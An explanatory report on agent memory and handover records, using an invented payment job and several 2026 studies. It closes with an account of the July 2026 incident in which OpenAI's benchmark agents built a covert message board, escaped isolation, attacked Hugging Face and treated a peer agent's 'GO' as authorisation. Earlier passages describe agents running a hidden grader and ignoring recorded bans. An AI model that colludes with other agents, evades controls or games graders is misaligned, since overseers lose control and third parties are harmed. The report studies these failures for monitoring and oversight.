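The worked example is a fictional payment service with a bug in the code that handles incoming payment messages. The log records that a five-second lock and a filter on event identifiers both failed, and that writing an idempotency key before charging the customer fixed the bug. When an agent is about to edit the file containing that code again, a check returns the two failed attempts.

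Fixed rules, not a language model, generate the summary that agents read. It lists every issue with its status, fix and up to three recent failed attempts, along with all current decisions and the ten latest notes. An agent that reverses a decision can name the old one in the new entry. The old decision then disappears from the summary but stays in the log.

Agents rarely did this at first. When only the tool's technical description mentioned the option, 9 of 390 decisions used it, 8 of them in one session. A user reported summaries that contained contradictory decisions, with no sign of which was current. Malo and Qiu then added the option to the instructions that agents read at the start. After that, agents used it in two scripted tests, but in only 4 of 119 decisions in real work.

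Over six months, Malo and Qiu collected 3,228 entries from 27 of their own projects. Of 529 issues, 427 had a recorded fix, and 86 of those fixes followed at least one failed attempt. A warning might have helped a later agent in those 86 cases, but Malo and Qiu did not measure whether any warning prevented a repeated failure.

### Reusable instructions and the record of one run

A handover can mix information that should be kept for different lengths of time. "Compare every amount with its purchase order" is a rule for all future runs. "Invoice 12 is in doubt" is a fact about one night and should be removed once somebody has settled it.

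*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores the reusable instructions for a job separately from the record of each run. A runbook contains the job's phases, the instructions for each phase and the checks an agent must pass before moving on. Each run's record contains the current phase, the history, the check results and references to the evidence. If a required check fails, the agent stays in its phase and can see what is missing.

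The checks differ in strength. The harness can run a command and inspect the result, which is fairly strong evidence if the command is right. An agent that ticks a box on a checklist has only claimed that the item is done. For a payment job, the comparison with the purchase order should therefore be a command that the harness runs.

Lessons from failed runs can go into a new version of the runbook, but Qin and colleagues warn that "experience must be filtered before it becomes memory". In one case, repeated feedback from a benchmark could teach the system a convention that the task never mentioned. A payment job's runbook could gain a bad rule just as easily. If run 41 led somebody to write "a point always separates thousands", the reader would turn an English-style "€950.00" into €95,000.

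With StateM, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computer tasks, versus 83.1% in a public reference result. But the researchers had developed the runbook on the same benchmark, and the reference result came from a different version of the agent software. In a fairer test, on business tasks held back during development, the score rose only from 84.4% to 85.8%. The results also combine the effects of the runbook and the software that enforces it, so they don't isolate the effect of the remembered lessons.

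An operator who changes models may need to review old lessons. The runbook developed with GPT-5.5 also helped two GPT-5.6 models, but it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 82.7% to 82.0% until the researchers adapted it.

### Notes on past failures

*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent to write notes from a session's trace. These include "hindsight notes" on errors and unproductive approaches, along with the eventual solution or the reason for giving up. A later agent can search them by error message or affected component.

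In one example, a library catalogue removes titles such as "Mr." from authors' names, so a name consisting only of "Mr." becomes empty and can cause problems elsewhere. The note describes the problem, gives corrected code and lists other tasks where it could occur. The note-taking agent stores general lessons like this one separately from those that apply to one project.

To test the notes, the researchers ran 151 programming tasks twice, the second time with notes from the first.

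| | First run | Second run, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 64 | 61 |
| Average tokens | 104,000 | 93,000 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 54.4% |

The gain was about two more solved tasks out of 151. The study reports no second run without notes, so chance could explain the gain. The second run also repeated the same tasks, which is easier than applying a lesson to new tasks.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled version of this kind of review that looks for patterns in past sessions and curates the stored memories.

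### What a failure entry should contain

None of these systems was designed to handle a payment whose outcome is unknown. An operator can combine their useful parts in a handover record that has one entry per problem and seven fields per entry.

| Field | What it should contain | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | What happened, apart from any suspected cause | A wrong diagnosis becomes a fact for the next run |
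| Evidence | The trace step, document or service reply that supports it | Nobody can check the entry |
| Affected state | The payments, files or resources involved | The next run repeats or overlooks a side effect |
| Status | Open, fixed or unknown | An agent treats a doubtful result as settled |
| Author | The person, agent or part of the harness that wrote it | A guess by an agent looks like a finding by the operator |
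| Time | When the author observed it and last checked it | An old observation passes for the current state |
| Lapse condition | The event that makes the entry obsolete | A temporary workaround becomes permanent |

"Open" means that the problem exists and still needs attention, while "unknown" means that nobody has established what happened. An agent that took "unknown" to mean "unpaid" might pay invoice 12 twice.

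Where possible, a warning about a past failure should expire when a specified event occurs rather than after a fixed time. PROJECTMEM stops warning about failed attempts after 30 days, a default that Malo and Qiu did not test. If a supplier sends invoices every three months, a warning about a failure on one invoice would expire before the next one arrived.

### The record that run 42 should load

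In the invented example, the operator has stopped the sandbox and revoked the old access token. The payment service lists no payment for invoice 12, but it doesn't guarantee how soon a payment will appear, so the operator still doesn't know whether the payment went through.

```
HANDOVER RECORD FOR RUN 42 (invented)       last checked 09:40

START        New run. Do not resume run 41's checkpoint.
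DO NOT PAY   Invoices 1 to 11, except the correction in H2.

H1  OPEN     The reader misread a continental amount
  Observed   Invoice 7 has "€1.200,00"; the reader gave 1.20
  Evidence   Invoice 7; run 41 trace, model call at 02:07:24
  Affects    Any invoice in this notation
  Do         Compare every amount with its purchase order
  Author     Duty officer, 08:50
  Lapses     When the reader passes tests in both notations

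H2  OPEN     The supplier of invoice 7 is owed €1,198.80
  Observed   The payment agent sent €1.20 instead of €1,200.00
  Evidence   Payment service's books; purchase order
  Affects    Invoice 7, which the database lists as "paid"
  Do         Pay €1,198.80 once, under a key for invoice 7
             that ends in "correction-1"
  Author     Duty officer, 08:55
  Lapses     When the service confirms the correction

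H3  UNKNOWN  The payment for invoice 12 is in doubt
  Observed   Payment of €640 begun at 02:13:58, no outcome
  Evidence   Run 41 trace; no payment listed at 09:10
  Affects    Invoice 12
  Do         Ask the service again before sending anything
             Key: supplier-318/2026-0417/payment
  Author     Harness, 02:14; duty officer, 09:10
  Lapses     When the service confirms one payment of €640

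H4  OPEN     Invoices 13 to 20 are unpaid
  Observed   The platform killed the container at 02:14;
             reason unknown
  Evidence   Hosting platform's log; payment service's books
  Affects    Eight invoices
  Do         Pay them after the checks below
  Author     Harness, 02:14; duty officer, 09:15
  Lapses     When the service confirms all eight payments

H5  FIXED    Run 41 left a sandbox running
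  Observed   Rented at 02:00:10 and never returned
  Evidence   Provider's list shows no machine at 08:40
  Affects    Nothing further
  Author     Duty officer, 08:40
  Lapses     After run 42 has read the provider's list again
```

The misreading and the debt have separate entries because paying the supplier would settle the debt without correcting the reader.

Before any payment, the harness should go through these checks:

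1. Load the record, and stop if it is missing or unreadable. A failure to read it must not count as "no problems".
2. Take the lock on the list of unpaid invoices and obtain a new access token.
3. Compare the payment service's completed and pending payments with the record and the company's database. Stop if they disagree in a way that the record doesn't explain.
4. Look up invoice 12 by its key. If the payment is complete, mark it as paid. If it is pending, wait. If neither, send it again with the same key, provided that run 41 used that key and the service still recognises it. Otherwise, hold it for a person.
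5. Give the reader test invoices in both notations, with the payment tool switched off. If it fails, have a person enter the amounts.
6. Compare each amount with the purchase order, using a fixed rule, and record the intended payment outside the container before sending it.

Anthropic's coding harness uses nearly the same order, but a coding agent can test its application freely, while a trial payment would move real money. The operator should release run 41's lock only once the harness enforces these checks.

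### Who may write or close an entry?

Agents should be able to report problems easily, but they shouldn't decide alone that a problem is solved. In run 42, any agent could open an entry or add evidence. The harness would close H2 once the payment service confirmed the correction, and the operator would close H1 after reviewing the reader's test results. Even a separate reviewing agent needs outside evidence, because Anthropic's evaluator readily approved faulty work.

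StateM has a similar rule for changes to its checks. An agent may add a stricter check to the current run if the runbook allows it, and a person can later decide whether to make it permanent. Removing or weakening a check that the user owns should need special permission. Qin and colleagues stress that the deployment has to enforce this, because the runbook is an ordinary file that an agent may be able to edit.

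The harness should fill in the author field itself. PROJECTMEM doesn't record who wrote an entry, so Malo and Qiu couldn't separate the agents' entries from their own. They also found that someone had deliberately written 94% of the entries, and nothing forces an agent to write one. For events that software can detect, such as a kill or a payment without an outcome, the part of the harness outside the container should open the entry.

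### What should load at the start?

Loading the entire record would soon leave too little room for the task. In one of Malo and Qiu's projects, which had 101 current decisions, the summary reached about 30,000 tokens. They estimate that a medium-sized project usually needs 800 to 1,500 tokens of start-up reading. Anthropic recommends using the smallest set of useful tokens, because models can become less precise at finding and combining information in long contexts.

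Run 42 should always load the open and unknown entries, the list of completed payments and the rules that apply to every invoice. It can load closed entries and full traces later, when an agent needs them. AI Engineer (2026) describes the same approach for agents' instructions: the harness loads a short description first, then the full text and supporting files when the task requires them.

Optional material is of little use if the agent doesn't know to look for it. The harness can solve this by tying the search to an action, as in PROJECTMEM, where an agent asks for a file's history before editing it. In the payment job, the harness could run the search itself and load a supplier's past problems just before each payment to that supplier. The agent would then see the reader's error, even though that error had produced no error message.

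### When several agents write at once

Suppose two agents read entry H3 at the same time. One adds that the service has confirmed the payment, and the other then saves its older copy, which still has the status "unknown". This erases the confirmation, so a third agent may pay again.

Adding entries to a log avoids this kind of overwriting, but PROJECTMEM has no lock between processes that write at the same time. If a crash cuts an entry short, its software rejects the broken line until somebody repairs it by hand. Two agents can also replace the same decision with different ones, and both new decisions remain in force.

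A version number can prevent lost updates. If both agents read version 4 of H3, the store accepts the first change as version 5 and rejects the second, so the second agent has to read the entry again. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's file-based memory has versions, permissions and controls for simultaneous access.

This protects only the record. To keep two agents from paying the same invoice, the harness also has to make each agent claim an invoice before paying it, and allow only one agent to claim each invoice.

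### How the operator sees the same record

If operators read a dashboard and agents read a separate memory file, the two can become inconsistent. An operator might mark invoice 12 as settled on the dashboard while run 42 still loads it as unknown. The dashboard and the agents should use the same entries, so that an operator's correction changes what the next run loads.

People and agents can have different views. Confucius shows its users detailed progress and file changes, but gives the agent a compressed summary. PROJECTMEM uses one log to produce a summary for agents, a one-screen briefing for people and a dashboard with a timeline. The operator can also open the log in a text editor.

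A shorter view can still leave out the important line, so the harness should save the exact text it loaded into each agent's context, along with the version of the record, in the trace of run 42. If the reader repeats the mistake, the operator can then check whether the warning about invoice 7 was missing from the reader's context or was there and had no effect.

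## Do later runs avoid failures that were recorded earlier?

The trace of the invented run 42 can show whether a warning reached the agent that needed it. The evidence is mixed on whether such a warning changes what the agent does. In a matched test with puzzles, agents repeated their mistakes about as often with notes as without them. In other tests, notes from earlier runs made later runs cheaper and less likely to stall.

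### What a fair test needs

One good night isn't enough to show that entry H1, the note about continental amounts, helps, because it could be luck, as with a single successful rerun. A fair test starts every run from the same saved state, with the same opportunity to fail, and gives the note to only some of the runs. The other runs should get an unrelated text of similar length, since extra text alone can change a model's answer.

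The operator also has to count repeated failures separately from successful tasks. With the note, the reader might read "€1.200,00" as €12.00 instead of €1.20. The recorded failure would not recur, but the supplier would still get the wrong amount.

Small tests can easily miss a real benefit. If the reader fails in 50% of runs without the note and 30% of runs with it, the operator needs about 90 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

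Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, express the benefit in terms of expected loss, where the loss is a number for how bad a wrong decision is:

value of a record to an agent = expected loss without the record − expected loss with it

How much a record helps depends on the agent as well as the record. In one example, an agent faces three decisions that depend on two facts, and the record contains only one of them. An ideal agent could use the record to reduce its expected loss from 0.375 to 0.25. The record doesn't help an agent that falls back on a default plan whenever a fact is missing, so that agent's expected loss stays at 0.375.

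### Retries from the same puzzle board

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that meets most of these conditions. It used Bolt Unscrew, a game in which screws hold boards in place and the player frees a board by moving its screws to empty holes. A move that frees no board uses up a hole. Once no hole is empty, the level is lost, but the game doesn't indicate this, and later moves have no effect.

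The researchers took 24 attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had lost a level. They restarted each level from the same board and gave the agent five minutes to try again under each of three memory conditions, which made 72 retries. A follow-up with six failures and three models added 54 retries.

| What the agent kept from the lost attempt | Levels completed, main test | Levels completed, follow-up | Same failure again, follow-up |
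|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Its history | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| A failure summary it had written itself | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

No retry completed its level, so the completion figures can't show whether memory helps. The levels may have been too hard to complete in five minutes, whatever the notes contained. In the main benchmark, the same model solved only two of the eight levels at this difficulty in an hour.

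The count of repeated failures is more informative. In 79% of the retries, the agent failed in exactly the same way as in the original attempt, and agents with the full history did so at least as often as agents without it. When the researchers repeated 15 of the retries, eight ended differently, so chance could explain the differences between the rows of the table.

In the 24 summaries from the main test, the agent never mentioned that the holes had run out and never proposed a different plan, which may be why the summaries helped so little. It always attributed the failure to its own execution or to missing information, for example that "the click did not register". In 15 summaries it recommended continuing with the plan that had failed. The agent hadn't always seen the final, lost board before it wrote, although in several cases earlier screenshots already showed the holes filling up.

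The experiment therefore tested only records that contained the wrong cause, and none with a correct one, such as "keep one hole empty". Other experiments in the paper suggest that correct information does change the behaviour it addresses. When the agent took over a lost board without help, it got back to a playable one in 8 of 24 cases. When one added sentence explained that the board could no longer be completed, it did so in 23 of 24. None of these runs completed the level either, and most agents that restarted after such a hint reached another dead end, typically within about two minutes. Similarly, a card with each game's rules raised the share of rules the agent could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed only from 50% to 60%.

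Stronger models may learn from their own attempts, though slowly. GPT-6 Astra, which could also write code, hit a dead end without freeing any boards in each of its first five attempts at one game level, then solved it on the eighth. A human player lost the first attempt at the same level, changed the opening moves and solved it on the third. This evidence comes from only one series of attempts by the model and one by the human.

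### A correct ban that agents ignored

Agents can also repeat a failure that was recorded correctly. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes over 220 experiments on two book recommendation systems at Amazon over twelve weeks. In each experiment, an agent changed the code or settings used to train a model, ran the training and kept the change if the results improved.

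For one of the systems, a human researcher kept a file of instructions and findings for the agents. It included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test." An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The agents still tried 100 epochs at least six times over several runs, each time claiming that the context was now different.

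On the other system, an agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its code six times in four experiments, before any training had finished. Over the whole campaign, the agents there lost about five experiments to settings already recorded as failures. An experiment there usually took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors.

Chandran and colleagues believe that the file made repeats rarer. This is plausible, because six repeats are a small share of the 150 or more experiments on that system, but the team had no runs without the file for comparison. Even a rare lapse matters in a payment job, because an agent that once ignored the line "DO NOT PAY invoices 1 to 11" in run 42's record could pay a supplier twice.

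### Where records have helped

Recorded lessons have helped more in tests where agents could apply them directly. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) had agents collect the specifications of every desktop graphics card that NVIDIA released between 1990 and 2024. One agent estimates how many cards exist and checks the collection, while another writes the collection program. After each run, both record lessons for later runs.

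Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 built up 54 such notes over six runs. Xie then ran the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 six times without the notes and six times with them.

| Average of six runs | Sonnet without notes | Sonnet with Opus's notes | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of work | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Cost | $9.40 | $5.13 | $5.05 |
| Products found, as a share of the run's own estimate | 93.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
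| Estimated number of products (range) | 320–411 | 266–359 | 265–303 |

The savings in rounds and cost are the best evidence here, although their size is uncertain. Individual runs cost between $3.62 and $9.85 with the notes and between $6.36 and $13.77 without them. Sonnet spent several rounds fixing errors it had made in reading Wikipedia tables when it didn't have the notes, but with them it avoided those tables and started from a list of known products. However, Xie didn't count how often each error recurred.

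The coverage figures are weaker evidence because each run divides the products it found by its own estimate of the total, so a low estimate raises the score. Three of the runs with notes arrived at exactly 266 products, which Xie considers the strongest sign that the notes improved the estimates. But in one of those runs, the agent justified the number by citing entries from earlier runs, so the agreement may only show that it copied them.

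Xie's results on a mathematics problem also show why failures should be counted separately from scores. Sonnet reached the top score in all 12 runs, with or without notes from Opus, but the agent that writes the solution ran out of turns before producing any code eight times without the notes and only once with them. On a much harder problem, six of 18 runs produced nothing because the agent used up its context before writing any code. Three of those six runs had at least 20 notes loaded.

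Lin and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether an agent uses the information in a record when it answers, with 3,075 questions about long conversations from three benchmarks. One model wrote a record of at most 4,096 bytes (roughly 700 words) for each conversation before seeing the questions. Two models then answered with no record, with the record, with passages from a keyword search of the conversation, with both the record and the passages, or with the complete history. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, for one of those two models, DeepSeek Flash.

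| Benchmark | No record | Record | Search | Record and search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 0.167 | 0.397 | 0.524 | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| LongMemEval-S | 0.080 | 0.388 | 0.410 | 0.598 | 0.668 |
| PersonaMem | 0.457 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.626 |

The record helped on all three benchmarks and also helped the other model, GPT-4.1-mini. Adding search to the record raised DeepSeek's score on LongMemEval-S by 0.21 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.26) but made little difference on PersonaMem. On LoCoMo, the record and search together scored slightly higher than the full history while using about 7% as many input tokens.

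These results support giving run 42 a short record and letting its agents search for the rest. The benchmarks test what a model can recall, so they don't show that agents with a record behave differently. A model could explain what went wrong with invoice 7 and still misread the next invoice.

### How a loaded record can mislead

A record can do harm in several ways even if the harness loads it at the right moment.

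| Fault | What could happen in run 42 (invented) |
|---|---|
| The entry is stale | The payment service lists invoice 12 as paid at 10:15, but the record still has the check from 09:10, and an agent pays again |
| A guess appears as a fact | An agent writes that the container ran out of memory, and the operator pays for a larger machine that doesn't help |
| A rewrite drops a detail | The shortened record lacks the words "except the correction in H2", and the supplier never gets the missing €1,198.80 |
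| The agent ignores the entry | The reader has the note about continental amounts in its context and still reads "€2.500,00" as €2.50 |
| The store has failed | The harness can't open the record, treats it as empty and starts again with invoice 1 |

Entries can remain out of date even when someone is updating the record. Lin and colleagues studied agents revising a record after the facts changed. The agents used an index of which entries depended on which to find what to update. In one test workspace, the index lacked the same four links in every repeat, so the agents could not at first edit two outdated items.

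Guesses can be hard to spot because some turn out to be right. In one of the real projects that Lin and colleagues followed, an agent rewrote the record without new evidence and added that an earlier revision was complete. This happened to be true, so a test that scored only the answers counted the rewrite as an improvement.

A lesson may also come from behaviour the operator wouldn't want repeated. During the development of Forage V2, one agent found and ran the hidden program that graded its work. In their review after the run, the agents recorded the program's grading criteria as an ordinary lesson, and later runs loaded it. Xie excluded the affected experiments and moved the agents into separate workspaces.

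Many automatically extracted lessons fail review. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work on one large program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The memory system proposed 340 decisions and dead ends for the permanent record, and only 106 passed review. The agent usually did the reviewing, and Helwig checked its reviews in batches.

When an agent rewrites a whole record, it may also lose correct information. In another project that Lin and colleagues followed, a rewrite improved the notes for one task but left out the state of a report in a different project. The next agent treated that state as unknown. When the researchers put the missing paragraph back, the record still fitted within its 8-kilobyte limit, so lack of space wasn't the cause.

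Much like the agents at Amazon, Helwig's agent ignored information it already had. In three consecutive sessions, it proposed building a subsystem that already existed, although the design documents were in its context each time. The proposals stopped after Helwig required the agent to consult an inventory first and added automatic warnings against rebuilding. Helwig made both changes at about the same time, so it is unclear which one helped.

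Too many warnings can make this worse, as false alarms do for human reviewers. One type of warning in Helwig's system used to appear with about four in five requests to build, investigate or decide something, and it was seldom useful. Helwig then limited warnings to requests that shared rare words with a stored entry. Over ten days, the system added warnings to three of 68 prompts, and Helwig judged them all relevant. But two of the three prompts were automatic messages, such as a notice that a task had finished, and nobody was going to act on them.

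### When the store itself stops working

If the software that saves and loads the record fails, the next agent starts with less information and may be unable to tell. In Helwig's system, small programs called hooks save material at the end of a session and load it later. Thirteen times in July 2026, a hook crashed before it finished saving the session because it tried to print a message after the program that started it had closed.

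A fault in a backup component caused a less obvious failure. To search by meaning, the system turns each text into a list of numbers. Its index accepted only lists of 1,024 numbers, but the backup model produced lists of 768, so the system rejected every one. Whenever the main model failed to respond, the system spent about 18 seconds loading a backup it could not use. In the worst case, it found the right warnings after 8.1 seconds but lost them because the hook had a three-second limit.

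Helwig detects such faults with a log and a check at the start of each session. Every hook logs each run, so a crash appears as a failure and a hook that has stopped running appears as a missing entry. The start-up check uses fixed rules, not a language model, to test 11 parts of the system. It prints one line that either confirms everything works or gives the fault and how to fix it. Among other things, it checks how recently the store took in new material, whether all the expected hooks ran, and whether the search model responds. It also warns if the text loaded at the start hasn't changed since earlier sessions, because the process that produces it may have frozen.

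Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, hooks ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, 84 of them in the first three weeks. Helwig reports that none of the failures was silent, but the count includes only failures that the log recorded. Helwig acknowledges that a hook could crash before it writes its entry, that the log itself could fail, and that nobody sees a mid-session fault until the next session starts.

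The harness in run 42 already stops if the record is missing. It could also catch an old copy by checking that the record lists run 41 as the latest run.

### Which remedies have evidence?

The best-supported remedy is to turn a repeated lesson into a check that the harness enforces. The failures described in Wu's written lessons recurred until the lessons became automatic checks. Chandran and colleagues had a similar experience. They first had a second agent review each training program and describe the faults for the first agent to correct, but the forbidden file operation kept returning. They then replaced the reviewer with an agent that makes the corrections itself before the program can run. On its first use, it fixed 14 faults, one of which would have made a job meant for eight processors run on only one for more than ten hours. It later caught the same kind of fault again.

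The correcting agent is a language model, so it can miss a fault or introduce a new one. A line of ordinary code can enforce a ban on 100 epochs without a model. Lin and colleagues included rules of this kind as a comparison in workspaces where models had to keep four linked projects consistent. A program that contained the rules as code got everything right without calling a model. This works only if somebody can state the lesson exactly, which is possible for the purchase-order comparison but not for "watch for unusual invoices".

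Whether the evidence supports updating only the affected entries depends on the model. Lin and colleagues compared this approach with letting the agent edit everything, in six workspaces with three repeats each. The table gives the share of items that were wrong after two rounds of changes.

| How the agent revised the record | DeepSeek Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in one pass | 12.8% | 0% |
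| Everything, then reviewed its own work | 18.8% | 0% |
| Affected entries only, in one pass | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Affected entries only, then reviewed its own work | 5.6% | 2.8% |

With self-review, restricting the edits reduced DeepSeek's error rate by 13 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 27). GLM made no errors when it could edit everything, so the restriction only kept it from editing the two outdated items the index had missed. Self-review seems to have made DeepSeek's unrestricted edits worse, which is a reason not to rely on an agent to repair its own record.

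Lin and colleagues also tested checks that run before the harness saves an update. One rule accepted a change only if it and everything it depended on passed. Over 12 sequences of updates, this rule reduced DeepSeek's final error rate from 4.8% to 2.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reduced the number of updates that damaged a correct entry from three to none. Rejecting a whole batch because one change had failed left 19.0% of items wrong at the end, which was worse than having no check, because good updates were lost along with the bad ones. GLM again made no errors, so checking only added overhead. The test supplied exact rules for every item, which an operator won't have for an entry such as a suspected cause.

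The five studies in this section give reasons for re-checking old entries, letting them expire and recording their provenance (where each entry came from), but none compares runs with and without these measures. Helwig's agent follows a fixed order of trust: running code and live output first, then facts established in the current session, then documents and stored memory, and finally what the model learned in training. It has to check a claim from memory before acting on it, for example by searching the code for a function that an old note mentions. Li's payment trials give this idea some indirect support, since agents that looked before acting seldom repeated a completed action, but looking couldn't reveal a payment that was still on its way.

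Provenance would have helped with two of the faults above. If every entry had to name its evidence, the unsupported claim that a revision was complete would have stood out, and Xie could have traced the lesson from the hidden grading program to the run that produced it. Forage V2 stores each new observation as a new version instead of overwriting the old one, which preserves the history but leaves each agent to decide which version to believe. Malo and Qiu's default expiry limit of 30 days is still untested.

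Helwig has published a plan for testing the automatic warnings, with criteria fixed in advance. For 14 days, the system would log each warning without showing it, while Helwig and the agent separately judged how often the agent began to rebuild something that already existed. The result would count in favour of the warnings if this happened at least twice and had happened less often in the previous 14 days at a similar workload, and against them if it never happened despite at least five hidden warnings. Because the work will differ between the two periods, even a clear result would be weaker evidence than retries from the same starting state.

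## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show about watching many agents?

In 2026, agents at OpenAI began using a shared store of software packages to pass information between runs that the company meant to keep separate. By 13 July, about 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and June, but the company did not identify its own agents as the likely source of the attack until 20 July.

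Two accounts from 26 August 2026 provide most of the evidence. One is OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its response. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

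### How separate runs became a group

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

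All the agents installed software from the same store, Artifactory, and found they could leave messages there for agents in other runs. Many had tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this improvised message board. In the first three hours of the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents got past the controls around them and into outside systems by combining leaked credentials with software flaws, some of them previously unknown.

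OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to compute the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that submitted a computed flag would have passed, and the scores alone could not have warned OpenAI.

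### Who saw which signal

The table combines the two accounts. Times are in UTC.

| What was happening | Which signal existed | Who saw it and what they decided |
|---|---|---|
| **May.** Agents in training runs leave messages in Artifactory, and some reach the internet | The messages and the forbidden connections | In late May, an internal team notices both. OpenAI reports no action that followed |
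| **26–27 June.** Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert on 27 June about suspicious network activity | On-call staff trace it to the test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| **4–6 July.** Heavy agent traffic makes Artifactory unavailable | The outage and an alert on 5 July | Responders find the administrator access, shut Artifactory down and rebuild it, which also wipes the board |
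| **7–8 July.** Security tests resume on 7 July, and a new board appears the next day | The messages and the agents' written reasoning | Nobody at OpenAI responds |
| **11–13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face | Traces of the attack at both companies | Hugging Face detects it and cuts the agents off. OpenAI does not notice |
| **16–17 July.** Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | The public announcement | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
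| **19 July.** Agents break into OpenAI's research systems | An alert at 12:03 about unusual use of access rights | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| **20 July.** OpenAI examines files that the agents had stored with an outside service | Hugging Face credentials among the files | OpenAI compares findings with Hugging Face, identifies its own agents as the likely source and blocks the test |

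The alert of 27 June reached the on-call staff two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and they traced it correctly. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the test continue. They may have thought hostile activity was normal in a test of hacking ability, but this is a guess.

In early July, the responders closed the known route to administrator rights and removed the credential that new research runs had shared. The message board disappeared only as a side effect, and agents were leaving messages again within 63 hours after the rebuilt service went online. In Wu's terms for silent failures, the responders had removed a trigger but left the amplifier, a store through which separate runs could still communicate.

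Wiping the store also could not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. Serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more frequent over one training run. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents in July more likely to think of a message board. For a training run, a list of residual state should therefore include the model.

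The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which they had moved on to after Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, it would never have gone off. The two companies discovered the link when they compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory appeared in its investigation. According to SiliconANGLE, investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs of the attack, so there was plenty of evidence once somebody knew where to look.

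### What does a view of one run miss?

If an agent reads a message that another run left in a shared store, its trace may record the read but not identify who wrote the message. For example, if the reader agent in run 41 had saved a note in a shared folder saying that a point always marks decimals, and a separate refund job had used that note, the refund job's trace would show that an agent opened a file but would contain nothing linking the file to run 41.

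A harness could record which run wrote each item in a shared store and which runs read it, but only if the store can identify each run. Before the rebuild in July, many of OpenAI's research runs used the same Artifactory credential.

Such links can also outlast the agents that made them. The agent that started the main board concluded after several hours that its task was impossible. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for the first agent's notes, received them in a compressed file and went on to direct other agents' work. No operator had planned this handover record or could see it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier runs had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. An operator who looked only at those agents' run would not have known where the material came from.

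Work that is spread across many agents is hard to judge by looking at any one of them. The new agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the new agent.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A reviewer with only the first agent's trace would see the permission but might not realise that it came from another agent with no authority to give it.

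Some warning signs appear only when activity is added up across runs. One agent asking for a missing file looks harmless, but it is suspicious when 53 agents from separate runs post in the same place within three hours. The outage of 4 July was another such sign, since the combined traffic caused it. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A monitor could have raised an alarm by counting how many runs were writing to the same unexpected place, without interpreting any messages.

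Even so, watching runs one at a time would have helped. Many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one that refused to take part called it "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

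The claim is plausible, although recorded reasoning can be incomplete. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, and it cites no outside check of the claim. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June.

What OpenAI knew was divided between teams. An internal team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June. But in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Each signal could be mistaken for a small, familiar problem, such as a quirk in training, a noisy security test or an overloaded server.

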